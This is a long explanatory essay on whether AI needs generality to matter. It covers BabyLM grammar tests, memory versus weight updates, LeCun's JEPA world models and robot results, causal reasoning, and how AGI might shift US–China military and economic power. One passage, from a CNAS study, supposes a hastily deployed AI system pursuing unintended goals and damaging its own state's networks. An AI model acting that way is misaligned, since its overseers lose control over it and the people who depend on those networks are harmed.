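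Since 2023, researchers have tried to narrow this gap in an annual competition, the BabyLM Challenge. Entrants train a model on at most 100 million words, which is more than a 13-year-old has heard, or at most 10 million in a harder category.

The main grammar test, BLiMP, has 67,000 pairs of sentences such as "The dogs bark" and "The dogs barks". A model gets a pair right if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability, so guessing would score 50 per cent. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) reports that the best model scored 81 per cent after training on 10 million words and 86 per cent after 100 million. Individual people score about 90 per cent.

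Better methods can evidently replace a great deal of training text. In *Reading Without a Reader* (2026), a conventional model with 410 million weights scored 80.5 per cent after training on roughly 230 billion words. The BabyLM model matched that score with 10 million words, although it was trained to fill gaps as well as to predict the next word. Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* that changes to a model's design or training objective have worked best. Many entrants had instead tried presenting easy text first, as parents do.

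But BLiMP makes the models look closer to children than they are. English speakers turn "The boy who is smiling is happy" into a question by moving the second "is" to the front, because it belongs to the main clause. A learner that simply moved the first "is" would produce "Is the boy who smiling is happy?" Bazin and colleagues found that a standard model did little better than chance on questions like this, and that raising its training text from 10 to 50 million words did not help. Children master such grammar by about five, after hearing some 50 million words. The models also go through their training text several times, whereas children hear most sentences once.

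Many people consider the comparison unfair because evolution prepared the child's brain. Noam Chomsky argued that children hear too little to work out grammar from examples alone, so they must be born with constraints on which grammars to consider. If he is right, a fair count of the child's data would include whatever evolution contributed. Bazin and colleagues think the BabyLM results don't settle whether inborn grammar is necessary, because the models' failures don't prove that it is and their successes are too limited to prove that it isn't.

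Children also see and touch what people are talking about, and they get replies, so *Reading Without a Reader* treats its comparison with children as rough. Adding these things to models' training has not closed the gap so far. No entry in the 2024 competition beat the organisers' own models that learned from pictures and text, and in 2025 models that could practise with a teacher model generally did worse than those that only read. These results are weak evidence against the objection, because captioned pictures provide much less than a child's experience. Blind children are a better test. They learn to speak at nearly the usual age, which suggests that sight, at least, is not essential.

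The objections may explain the gap, but an employer would still want a system that could learn a job in weeks. They also suggest that, if a model's training corresponds to both evolution and childhood, it would be fairer to compare how much experience the trained model and a person each need to learn one more thing. The model may need very little to learn within its context window, since GPT-6 Astra learned unfamiliar games in about half as many moves as people. Getting knowledge into the weights takes far more, as the 64 paraphrases of each trivia fact show.

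Frank found that children get faster at learning new words as they learn more of them, but language models do not, even when they train on speech addressed to children. The models' weights were changing throughout training, so a system that could update its weights all day might still lack something that children have.

### Is external memory enough?

Some of the best evidence for external memory comes from the ARC-AGI-3 games, where a different harness raised Astra's score sharply with no change to its weights. A manager can also read notes, correct a mistake in them or delete a customer's details, which is very difficult when knowledge is spread across billions of weights.

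Notes are also cheaper to serve, because operators would lose the savings from batching if every user had a different model. Giving each of a million users a personal copy of a model with 70 billion one-byte weights would take 70 petabytes of storage. Small add-ons would need far less, but the results from Gupta and colleagues suggest that updates small enough to avoid forgetting may not teach the model much.

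The case for changing the weights is strongest for skills. An experienced nurse can often tell that a patient is getting worse before she can say why, and she could not pass this skill on in a page of notes. A system that relied on notes would also have to find the right one each time, while knowledge in the weights is available without a search. Akinrele and colleagues consider it a gap in today's systems that memory remains "largely external to the model". In 2016, Kirkpatrick and colleagues, including Hassabis, had already called the lack of continual learning a key barrier to AGI.

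By the definition of AGI used here, it doesn't matter where a system stores its memories if it can do what a person with lasting memory can do. The games were short and had fixed rules, so they don't show that notes would be enough for a year on a hospital ward. The experiments on weights don't show that updating weights is ready to replace notes either, because they used small models and taught them mostly isolated facts. A system could also combine the two by keeping notes during the day and training on the useful ones at night. It would then have to judge which of the things it learned that day were true and worth keeping, and improving the notes or the weight updates wouldn't give it that judgement.

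## Does general cognition need a model of the physical world?

Even a system with a perfect memory might know the physical world only from what people have written about it. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, thinks this is the wrong way to build intelligence. The News' *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence* quotes him telling Wired that language models are getting very good at writing code, but that this is "not going to lead to human-level intelligence at all". He was milder in June 2026, when he allowed that better language models could be one path, but "kind of a slow way", according to Observer's *How Yann LeCun’s Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today’s A.I. Race* (2026).

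He argues that text is unusually easy to predict. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), covers a talk he gave in Seoul that October. He argued there that predicting the next word works well for code and mathematics, but that most real-world events are much less predictable. A teenager can learn to drive in a few hours of practice, yet nobody has built a car that can drive itself everywhere.

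The teenager has also spent years watching things move. LeCun has estimated in talks that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. At 2 megabytes a second through the eyes, that is about 10¹⁴ bytes, roughly as much data as the text used to train the largest language models. He wants machines to learn from this kind of experience and build a world model, an internal model that predicts how the environment will change, including in response to actions. His company, AMI Labs, has raised $1.03 billion to build such systems, so he, like his opponents, has a financial interest in the argument.

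### Predicting an encoding instead of a picture

In 2022 LeCun proposed a design called a joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. A version that takes account of actions learns as follows:

1. A network called the encoder turns the current camera image into a list of numbers, its encoding.
2. A second network, the predictor, takes this encoding and an action, and predicts the encoding of the next image.
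3. The encoder processes the image that actually came next.
4. The training program measures the distance between the predicted encoding and the real one, and adjusts the weights to reduce it.

The program never compares pixels. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) explains that this should help because a model that has to generate the next image must try to predict details nobody can predict, such as the exact position of every leaf on a tree. An encoding can leave out the leaves and keep the path of a moving ball.

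To plan, the system encodes a picture of the goal and looks for actions whose predicted result is close to it. Suppose each encoding is just two numbers, with the present at (2, 1) and the goal at (5, 1). The system predicts that moving right will give (3, 1) and moving up will give (2, 2). If distance is the sum of the differences between the numbers, the first result is 2 from the goal and the second is 4, so the system moves right. It then takes a new picture and plans again. Real encodings are far larger, and a robot can move in endlessly many ways, so the system scores the predicted results of a random batch of actions, keeps the best actions, samples new ones near them, and repeats this for several rounds.

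This training can reach zero error with useless encodings. If the encoder gives every image the same encoding, say (0, 0), the predictor can always answer (0, 0) and be right. Researchers call this collapse. V-JEPA 2 avoids it by taking the target encodings from a second encoder, whose weights are a running average of the first one's and are not adjusted directly by the error. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) says that researchers have only a limited theoretical understanding of why this works. Its method instead adds a penalty unless the encodings spread out in a bell-shaped cloud, which it checks along 1,024 random directions. Identical encodings would form a single point and incur a large penalty. A simpler remedy is to train the encoder beforehand and then freeze it.

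LeWorldModel has only 15 million weights and trains on one graphics chip in a few hours. Its prediction error rose sharply when an object in a simulated scene jumped to a new place, but not significantly when an object changed colour, so it had learned something about how objects move. But pictures reconstructed from its predictions lost details such as the angle of a robot's hand. Leaving out detail has advantages, but the encoder may drop something that a later task needs.

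### Results with robots

LeCun also worked on V-JEPA 2, which learned from more than a million hours of internet video by predicting the encodings of hidden parts. Assran and colleagues then froze the encoder and trained a predictor on less than 62 hours of video of people operating a robot arm. They tested it on arms in two laboratories that were not in the video. The table gives success rates for one laboratory, with ten trials per task. Octo is a model that imitates human operators, and Cosmos is a video generator from Nvidia that the team adapted for planning.

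| Task | V-JEPA 2 | Octo | Cosmos |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| Grasp a cup | 60% | 10% | 0% |
| Grasp a box | 20% | 0% | 20% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 80% | 10% | 0% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 50% | 10% | 0% |

V-JEPA 2 took 16 seconds to choose each action. Cosmos took 4 minutes, even though it considered only a tenth as many candidates. But at 16 seconds an action, the 18 steps allowed for moving a cup would still take nearly five minutes. The team also had to try several camera positions to find one that worked. For tasks that involved picking up an object and placing it, the team gave V-JEPA 2 pictures of two intermediate stages. Without these pictures, the system would have had to plan further ahead, where prediction errors build up and the number of possible plans grows exponentially.

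In *RoboJEPA*, Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026) removed the intermediate pictures. They trained models of up to 8 billion weights on data from 12 kinds of robot and gave each a single picture of the finished task. The largest model grasped an object in 67 per cent of trials, lifted one in 50 per cent, and picked one up and placed it in 27 per cent. A rival model, π0.5, which takes instructions in words, succeeded in 5, 0 and 53 per cent. Zholus and colleagues warn that the models differed too much in training and instructions for a direct comparison, and suspect that the word "lift" was rare in π0.5's training data. Still, π0.5 was built on a model trained on pictures and text, and it did about twice as well at picking up and placing, the hardest task. That is some evidence against the view that language models cannot lead to general intelligence.

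RoboJEPA learned harder tasks as its training computation grew. In simulation, models learned to move the arm at around 10²⁰ FLOP, to steer round an obstacle at 10²¹ and to push an object towards a target at 10²². The largest run used about a two-hundredth of the computation estimated for GPT-4, but making the models much bigger may not be enough for them to catch up with people soon. Zholus and colleagues fitted a scaling law to the prediction error and found that the error was already close to the lowest level possible with the available data. They think further progress will probably need more varied recordings of robots at work.

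These experiments also complicate LeCun's comparison with a child. A million hours of video is more than 60 times the 16,000 hours a four-year-old has seen, yet V-JEPA 2 usually failed to grasp a box, so the amount of visual experience can't fully explain the child's abilities. The child has also spent much of that time acting, while RoboJEPA's training data contained 6,692 hours of recorded actions from many different bodies.

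### Worlds made of pixels

Other developers do build models that generate pixels. Google DeepMind announced one, Genie 3, in August 2025. A user describes a place in words and walks around it while the model draws 24 images a second. Genie 3 stores no map of the place and generates each image from the earlier ones and the user's movements. DeepMind reported that a scene stayed consistent for a few minutes, and that the model could reproduce what something had looked like up to about a minute earlier.

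DeepMind also acknowledged that agents could perform only a limited range of actions in these worlds, that several independent characters were hard to simulate, and that real places were reproduced inaccurately. A few minutes is long enough for an agent to practise finding a door, but not to learn how to run a warehouse. The model's advantage over JEPA is that people can see its predictions, and an agent built for ordinary camera images can practise inside it.

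For planning, the evidence so far somewhat supports LeCun's view. Besides the poor results with Cosmos, *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a survey, describes a study which found that training a video model to predict, rather than to reconstruct its input, made its internal states useful for choosing actions. But the Cosmos comparison used only one generator and one kind of robot arm, with a slow search, so it does not rule out generative models in general.

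### Seeing and doing

A system can predict well and still be wrong about what its own actions will do. Judea Pearl, the computer scientist Bishop was answering, arranges three kinds of question as a ladder. Association concerns what one observation suggests about another, intervention what would happen if somebody changed something, and counterfactuals what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different.

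Suppose a hospital has 200 patients, half of them severely ill. Doctors give a drug to 80 of the severe cases and 20 of the mild ones, with these recovery rates:

| | With the drug | Without the drug |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Severe cases | 50% | 30% |
| Mild cases | 90% | 80% |

Someone who only observes will find that patients who took the drug recovered less often:

with the drug: 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 90% = 58%

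without it: 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 80% = 70%

But the drug helps both groups. The first figure is low because most of the people who took the drug were very ill. If severity is the only such difference between the patients, the effect of giving the drug to everyone, or to nobody, is:

everyone: 0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 90% = 70%

nobody: 0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 80% = 55%

So the drug looks harmful by 12 points in observational data, while an intervention would show a benefit of 15. Even these figures aren't enough to answer a counterfactual question, such as whether a severely ill woman who took the drug and recovered would have recovered without it. If the drug never prevents a recovery, the chance is 60 per cent, since 30 of every 50 such patients would have recovered anyway. If it helps some people and harms others, the chance could be as low as zero.

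Pearl argues that observational data cannot answer the higher questions without assumptions about what causes what. Learning by predicting text need not confine a language model to the lowest rung, because the text includes reports of experiments, from which the model can learn what happened when other people intervened. An agent can also intervene itself when it runs a program, changes one line and runs it again. GPT-6 Astra had to learn the ARC-AGI-3 games by trying the controls.

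Tests of causal reasoning in language models have given mixed results. In 2023 Emre Kıcıman and colleagues asked GPT-4 which of two things, such as altitude and temperature, caused the other, and it was right 97 per cent of the time. They also found signs that it had memorised much of the test. That year Zhijing Jin and colleagues generated questions from formal causal models, some with invented words in place of familiar causes, so that memory would help less. On questions from all three rungs, GPT-4 scored 62 per cent, or 70 per cent when prompted to work through the causal steps, compared with about 50 for guessing. The reasoning models of 2026 are far stronger and would probably do better, so these scores are a poor guide to them. The tests do show, though, that a model may know a causal fact without being able to derive a new one.

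World models built for planning have a similar weakness. Vakalis (2026), in *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, tested three copies of LeWorldModel on a simulated running animal. The animal's current speed could be read from the models' encodings reasonably well. Vakalis then varied the commands to the animal's joints and compared the actual effect on speed five steps later with the effect each model predicted. All three models were less accurate than a prediction of no effect. Their encodings changed in broadly the right way overall, but the part that represented speed changed in the wrong direction and by too much. Five models of another design made less severe errors but were barely better than predicting no effect. Training a system on images and actions therefore doesn't guarantee that it will learn what its actions do.

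### World models inside systems trained on text

The strongest evidence against LeCun comes from networks that seem to have formed world models without visual input. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small transformer on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without showing it a board or telling it the rules. They then trained a probe, a second small network that predicts a fact from the first network's internal state. The probe identified the contents of the board's squares with an error rate of 1.7 per cent, compared with 26.2 per cent when the transformer had random weights.

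A probe can find information that a network never uses, so Li and colleagues also edited the internal state to represent a different board. The network's predictions changed to moves that were legal on the new board. Larger models contain similar representations. In 2023 Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark found that a simple probe could estimate the latitude and longitude of places from the internal state of Llama 2, a model trained on text.

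But these internal maps can be badly wrong in ways that ordinary tests miss. Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions from taxi rides in New York. The best of them gave valid directions almost every time, but when the researchers reconstructed the street map that the directions implied, it contained impossible streets, some passing over others. Closing 1 per cent of the streets cut one model's accuracy from nearly 100 per cent to 67 per cent. In later work, Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer that predicted the orbits of planets well. When they trained it further to predict the forces involved, its answers did not follow Newton's law of gravity.

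Othello may have been a favourable case, because Li's best results came from millions of randomly generated games, which include many positions that good players avoid. Vafa and colleagues likewise found that models trained on random routes formed better maps than models trained on efficient ones, which leave out many side streets. This suggests that the variety of the data may matter as much as whether it comes from text or a camera. Training on nearly everything people have written provides plenty of variety on some subjects but very little on others, such as how hard to grip a wet glass.

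### Does AGI need a body?

A system can model the physical world without having a body. An architect who cannot move her arms still knows which wall holds up the roof. If AGI has to match people only at cognitive tasks, it must be able to work out things like that, but it doesn't have to do physical work such as carrying bricks. Hassabis's definition is broader, since it includes controlling a body as well as an athlete does.

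Some embodied theories of mind predict that a system could not acquire physical knowledge without a body. Children with some forms of spinal muscular atrophy never walk, yet researchers have generally found their intelligence to be normal. This suggests that walking isn't necessary, but because these children still see, touch and get some response from the world, it doesn't show that a system could do without any experience of acting. A system might get enough of that experience from simulations or by directing people to act for it. The results from Othello and New York show that a network can learn part of a world from records alone, but nobody has shown that it can learn everything a person knows about the physical world this way.

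For industrial and military use, the definition of AGI matters less than the task. AGI without a body could design a part, find a flaw in an enemy's software or plan a supply route, but it would need a person or a robot to repair a truck. Robots' present success rates are discouraging. A robot that lifts an object half the time is useless on a production line, and even one that succeeds 99 per cent of the time would drop ten parts in every thousand.

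Factories already use more than four million industrial robots, most of which have no general intelligence. Engineers make this possible by putting each part in the same place every time, so the robot can repeat a fixed movement. An army can do this in a depot but not on a battlefield, where the enemy will deliberately create situations the machine has not met. The need for a world model also varies widely within one army, because a drone that only has to fly and recognise a target needs much less physical understanding than a machine that has to clear a building.

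## Why is general rather than narrow AI said to be what would shift the balance of power?

If an army can buy one machine to recognise targets and another to load trucks, it isn't obvious why the balance of power should have to wait for a machine that can do everything. Few people who believe this set out their reasons in order. Taken together, their reasons make an argument like this:

1. Narrow AI takes over some tasks, especially prediction, and leaves the rest to people.
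2. A state's power depends on many connected tasks, so the ones left to people limit what it gains from AI.
3. Only a general system can take over all of them, including the research that produces new weapons and industries.
4. Any gain within the human limit is too small to shift the balance of power.
5. Therefore only a general system would shift it.

Writers usually leave step 4 unstated, but the conclusion doesn't follow without it.

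### Prediction and judgement

The best support for step 1 comes from the economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay. According to Georgia Tech, where Lindsay works, they divide a decision into data, prediction, judgement and action. Suppose a drone films a vehicle on a road at night. The film is the data, and an AI system uses it to predict a 90 per cent chance that the vehicle is an enemy fuel truck and a 10 per cent chance that it is a bus. Someone still has to judge how bad it would be to hit a bus, compared with letting a truck escape.

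If the commander considers hitting a bus 20 times as bad, and p is the probability that the vehicle is a truck, firing makes sense only when:

p × 1 > (1 − p) × 20

This requires p to be above 20/21, or about 95 per cent, so the commander should hold fire. If hitting a bus were only five times as bad, the threshold would be 5/6, or about 83 per cent, and the commander should fire on the same prediction.

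In *Prediction and Judgment*, Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022) argue that as machine learning makes prediction easier, good data and clear judgement become more valuable. A drone system that finds 1,000 vehicles a night instead of ten creates a hundred times as many decisions about whether to strike. The commander could program a threshold for striking into the drone, but one chosen for an empty road may be wrong near a hospital. Reliable data is also scarce in war, and the enemy has reason to corrupt it. An earlier version, *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020), describes human judgement as both a strength and a liability. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect AI to make people more important in war, and to bring friction and uncertainty rather than sudden shifts in military power.

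This argument is about statistical prediction and does not by itself show that a machine with judgement would be decisive. It also predates today's agents, which already choose many of their own next steps.

"Judgement" here can mean the ability to weigh harms as an experienced officer would, which an AGI would have by definition. It can also mean the authority to decide what the state wants, which a machine can have only if the government hands it over. If the government kept that authority, people would still be in charge, but they might spend a few hours on each campaign instead of a few minutes on each target.

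### Why the slowest task matters

Step 2 has a simple mathematical form, which the computer engineer Gene Amdahl used in 1967 to work out how much a program gains from extra processors:

total speed-up = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

Here s is the share of the original working time that AI takes over, and k is how many times faster AI does that work.

Suppose a navy needs ten years to develop a new sensor. AI can take over nine years' worth of the work, so s is 0.9. Only people can do the remaining year's work, such as deciding which odd test results matter. If AI works ten times as fast as people, its part takes 0.9 years and the whole project takes 1.9 years, a speed-up of 5.3. Even if AI does its part instantly, the project still takes a year, so the speed-up can never exceed 10.

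| Share of work that AI does | AI 10 times as fast | AI 1,000 times as fast | AI instantaneous |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |
| 100% | 10 | 1,000 | no limit |

Automating 90 per cent of the work can make the whole job at most 10 times faster, because people still have to do the rest. Automating 99 per cent raises that limit to 100 times, and automating the last 1 per cent removes it. A general system that did all the work only ten times as fast as people would therefore match a collection of narrow systems that did 90 per cent of it instantly. This is the strongest reason to think that generality matters more than exceptional ability at particular tasks.

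But the formula assumes that the project needs a fixed amount of each kind of work. Often people can do less of one by doing more of another. If running more simulations left the navy's staff with only a fifth as many odd results to puzzle over, their year of work would shrink to about ten weeks, and the ceiling would rise from 10 to 50. Economists often use the Cobb–Douglas model, in which different kinds of work can partly replace one another. In that model, making 90 per cent of the work 1,000 times as productive raises output about 500-fold (1,000^0.9), whereas Amdahl's formula gives 9.9. The easier it is to substitute one task for another, the more a state can gain from narrow AI.

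An AGI would still face limits that don't come from people. If the navy spent its final year waiting for winter storms to test the sensor in, an AGI would have to wait too, and its ceiling would also be 10.

The formula also doesn't support step 4, because a tenfold speed-up is already very large. Pruet and colleagues imagine that AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times as fast from 2030. By 2040, navies would have technology otherwise expected in 2130. The United States plans to build twelve Columbia-class submarines. Before the last one was deployed, submarine detection would be fifty years ahead of the level planners had expected it to face at retirement. Russia and three NATO countries rely on such submarines being hard to find, since they carry the nuclear missiles meant to survive a first strike.

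Nobody has shown that narrow AI could instantly do 90 per cent of a research programme, which would be very demanding. But if it could, a state would not need AGI to upset the nuclear balance.

### What general systems might change

Research is central to the argument because it can remove other limits, for instance by finding a substitute for a scarce metal. Pruet and colleagues point out that science has always needed people, which has limited its speed and made big advances expensive and hard to hide. They think AI could change relations between states by altering what force can achieve, changing which resources states need, and helping them understand their rivals.

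The main uncertainty about force is whether AI will speed up science at all. Pruet and colleagues quote the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who warn that AI could slow science down if it makes good predictions from wrong theories and researchers then keep those theories for longer. Pruet and colleagues also quote Microsoft's chief executive, who has a commercial interest in AI and whose goal is to fit the next 250 years of chemistry and materials science into 25, another tenfold speed-up.

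Pruet and colleagues ask whether a country with ten times as much AI computing as its adversary would make discoveries decisively faster. If useful thresholds require far more computing than anyone has yet bought, only the United States and perhaps China will reach them. If they require little computing, small groups may be able to build destabilising weapons. Pruet and colleagues also note that leading models have tended to improve at mathematics, coding and writing together, so the first state to reach one threshold may be the first to reach many, whereas having the best chess program gives a state no such lead in other fields.

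The pace of AI improvement also affects the risk of war. If the benefits build gradually, a state that is behind has little reason to attack, but if they arrive abruptly and would leave it helpless, an early attack on its rival's AI programme may seem less bad than waiting. Pruet and colleagues place "spiky" AI between these cases, meaning systems that are extraordinary in a few areas, such as breaking into computers, and ordinary elsewhere.

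Understanding a rival includes discovering its secrets and planning further ahead than it can. British intelligence invented public-key cryptography, a way to exchange coded messages without first sharing a secret key, and kept it hidden for years until outside researchers invented it too. A sufficiently capable AI system could expose other technical secrets without spies by inventing the same things itself.

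Pruet and colleagues describe planning traps that only someone who looks further ahead can see. Suppose an army can save money by sending all its supplies through one port, but the seventh step of the plan leaves the port open to a blockade. A staff that can look only five steps ahead will choose the port, and an enemy that can look eight steps ahead can set the trap by making the port cheap. Chess programs already look further ahead than people despite being entirely narrow, but planning a real supply route takes much broader knowledge because it also involves weather, contracts and frightened dock workers.

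OpenAI, which published the paper, sells general systems and has an interest in their being seen as important. But Pruet and colleagues acknowledge that none of the officials and experts they interviewed was confident they could predict how AI would affect international security.

### From a capable machine to a more powerful state

CNAS assumes that AGI exists or soon will, and lists five ways it could alter the balance of power between the United States and China. In each, several things have to happen after AGI is built before the balance changes.

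The most familiar reason is economic growth. An AGI does office work and research for the price of its chips and electricity, so the economy expands without the twenty years it takes to raise and train more workers. The government taxes the extra output and spends the revenue on ships or loans to allies. If two economies start out equal and the one with AGI grows by 30 per cent a year while the other grows by 3, the first will be about ten times as large after a decade. *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* considers whether growth alone could bring what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to achieve "complete world domination". The leading country would not have to attack anyone or break any international norms.

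The second mechanism is influence over information. If people abroad come to rely on one state's AGI for news, schooling and official advice, that state can shape the answers they get or threaten to withdraw the service. CNAS wants the United States to offer other countries an alternative compatible with democracy, partly to limit the reach of authoritarian systems.

The third is new military capabilities. For example, an AGI might find a flaw in the enemy's air-defence software and suggest how to exploit it. The armed forces would then have to turn the suggestion into a working attack and train people to carry it out. If the enemy learned that its defences might fail, it might back down in a dispute without any fighting.

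Losing control of an AI system could reduce a state's power. A government afraid of coming second might deploy a system before testing it properly, and the system might then pursue unintended goals and damage the state's own networks or economy. According to Il Quotidiano del Sud's *Se Cina vincesse corsa all'Ia?* (2026), Jacob Stokes, who wrote the CNAS study, thinks such a system could harm both countries, so they share an interest in keeping control and talking to each other.

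The last mechanism CNAS describes is political. If an AGI replaces workers faster than they can find other jobs, voters may turn against the government, and leaders busy with unrest at home have less attention and money for dealing with rivals abroad. The same could happen to an ally. CNAS therefore recommends programmes to cushion AGI's social effects in other countries as well as in the United States.

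Generality matters most for economic growth and political effects, because a machine that replaces one occupation leaves the rest of the workforce largely unchanged. It matters less for influence over information, since a chatbot can sway its users without lasting memory or knowledge of physical work. CNAS adds the condition that AGI must do specific valuable tasks at a lower cost than the alternatives. For many military tasks, the alternative will be a narrow program, which may well be cheaper.

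### A century of weapons in a decade

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, makes the boldest case for a decisive military lead in *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 series of essays. He expects AGI systems to take over AI research and soon produce superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. He thinks a state with superintelligence would in effect have billions of scientists and engineers working day and night, who could make a century's advances in military technology in less than ten years. Zweibelson's fictional scenario similarly assumes that societies with AGI make a century's progress in several years.

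Aschenbrenner uses the 1991 Gulf War to show what a technological lead can do. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and had had time to dig in, and the American-led coalition barely matched it in troops, tanks and artillery. By his account, the coalition's technology was 20 to 30 years ahead, with guided weapons, early stealth aircraft and better tank sights. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks.

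If a state makes ten years of progress every year, a lead of two or three years puts it 20 to 30 years ahead, as far as the coalition was ahead of Iraq. Aschenbrenner also expects robots to build the new weapons and the economy to grow by tens of per cent a year.

He thinks this lead would overcome even nuclear deterrence. Better sensors would find submarines and mobile missile launchers, swarms of tiny drones would sabotage them, and factories would produce thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. He accepts that nobody knows the limits of science or how much frictions would slow progress, but he argues that a decisive advantage would not require anything godlike.

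The Gulf War is weaker evidence than it seems. The political scientist Stephen Biddle argued in 1996 that technology had such an effect only because the Iraqis made serious mistakes, such as digging poor defensive positions and posting too few sentries, that the coalition could exploit with better weapons. The coalition had also built its weapons long before the war. Its stealth aircraft had been in service since 1983, and its crews had trained with them for years. Even if a laboratory produced 25 years' worth of weapon designs in a few months, factories would still have to make the weapons and soldiers would have to learn to use them. Robot factories could shorten the wait, but robots are not close to building them while they still drop half of what they pick up.

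Nuclear deterrence is even harder to defeat, because a single surviving submarine can destroy several cities. If an enemy has ten submarines at sea, and the attacker has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others, the chance of destroying all ten is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent. Few governments would accept a 40 per cent chance of losing cities. To cut that risk to 1 per cent, the attacker would need about a 99.9 per cent chance of destroying each submarine.

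Even if Aschenbrenner is right, his argument depends more on speeding up AI and weapons research than on generality. It would still apply to a system that excelled at both kinds of research but fell short of AGI because it couldn't calm an angry customer or remember last year's stocktaking. He gives strong reasons to think that automating research would shift the balance of power, if it can be done, but not that the system would need every other human ability.

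### Do governments act on the claim?

American officials have worried about China reaching AGI first. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes how, in about 2021 and 2022, a general concern about the misuse of advanced AI narrowed to a concern that China might use AGI to gain "unspecified advantages". In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips and the equipment for making them. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that key officials became increasingly concerned about AGI after ChatGPT's release a month later, so fear of AGI was probably not the only motive for the controls. However, Jason Matheny, one of the people linked with the controls, had earlier worked at Oxford researching threats to humanity's survival.

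In January 2025 the Special Competitive Studies Project, a group outside government, complained in a memo to the president, *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)*, that the United States had no explicitly named national AGI programme and relied on small pilot projects. It proposed several programmes modelled on the Manhattan Project, including a large computing cluster on a military base near Washington under a general's command. The group said the reward would be "dominance for the next century". But it also expected the next "level" of AGI that same year, so it was using the term for something that arrives in stages, starting well below the full range of human cognition.

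The Cipher Brief's *America's AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War*, an opinion article from April 2026, describes American strategy as a bet on a decisive race to AGI. It criticises that strategy because, it says, AI has no single threshold that brings a decisive advantage. The spending and the chip controls fit that description, but they would also make sense for a government that only wanted better AI of every kind than China has, so they are weak evidence that Washington thinks only AGI matters.

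Stokes's recommendations come closer to treating AGI as a special danger. He wants Washington to rehearse when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI, and to prepare to copy or steal the technology if China gets it first. He also examines the option of a military strike, which led the South China Morning Post to report that the United States was being urged to consider one. According to Il Quotidiano del Sud, he replied that analysing an attack was different from recommending it. He considers a strike the option most likely to escalate, and doubts that it would work, since an AGI might run in many places or be easy to copy. It would also be hard to know when to act, because chips, data centres and skilled staff all have civilian uses and don't prove that a secret programme exists.

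China's position is harder to read. CNAS finds that AGI is moving up Beijing's list of priorities but is not the "North Star" it is in Silicon Valley, and may never be. Il Quotidiano del Sud reports that China's 15th Five-Year Plan mentions exploring paths towards AGI but does not make it a formal national goal. In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Chan (2026) told Congress that Chinese policymakers want AI as a general-purpose technology, something like electricity, and are not aiming for AGI. According to American Affairs, this view is perhaps the most influential in China. AEI's *China's AI Strategy* quotes a newsletter's observation that most delegates at the 2024 meeting of the national legislature thought AGI was a distant goal, detached from China's economic reality.

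Johnson (2025), in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy*, disagrees and calls AGI a top priority in the Communist Party's increasingly centralised planning of technology. Part of the disagreement may be about translation. The usual Chinese term, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI. A plan to support general-purpose AI in factories could therefore look, in English, like a plan to build a machine with human-level cognition. Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2022) devote a section of *China’s Advanced AI Research* to the question of what the term means.

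The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, or BIGAI, was founded in 2020 with backing from the city of Beijing and the national science ministry. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, it openly aims to build AGI and has chosen not to pursue very large language models. Its director, Zhu Songchun, who came from the University of California, Los Angeles, compares systems that learn from huge amounts of data to parrots. He would rather build something like a crow, which can work out how to use passing cars to crack a nut. The institute draws heavily on cognitive science and neuroscience. In 2024 it showed a simulated child called Tong Tong that could set itself small tasks, such as wiping up spilt milk.

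The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) also aims at AGI through basic research and the training of scientists, but it has been less wary of large models. In 2021 it announced a model with 1.75 trillion weights, ten times as many as GPT-3. Through the two institutes, China supports both sides of the dispute over whether AGI needs a better theory of cognition.

China is also spending heavily on robots. Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2025) describe this in *China's Embodied AI* as a third route to AGI, through machines that learn by acting in the physical world. A government doesn't have to believe in AGI to take that route, because a robot that works in a factory or carries ammunition is useful whether or not it leads to more general AI.

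## Could AI short of AGI shift the balance of power?

A robot that carries ammunition can be useful without shifting the balance of power. Refuting the claim that only AGI would shift it requires at least one clear case of lesser AI doing so.

In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), the political scientist Michael Horowitz argued that narrow AI was the kind most likely to affect armed forces, and with them the balance of power, over the next two decades. He compared AI with electricity and the combustion engine, which improve many weapons without being weapons themselves.

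### Money and reorganisation

The British navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918 with HMS *Furious*. Britain was the best at fighting with battleships, and its admirals wanted aircraft mainly to spot targets for the battleships' guns. The American and Japanese navies had invested less in battleships and had a vast ocean to cross, and they came to see the carrier as a moving airfield that could strike on its own. The United States reorganised its navy around that idea in the Second World War, and Britain fell behind.

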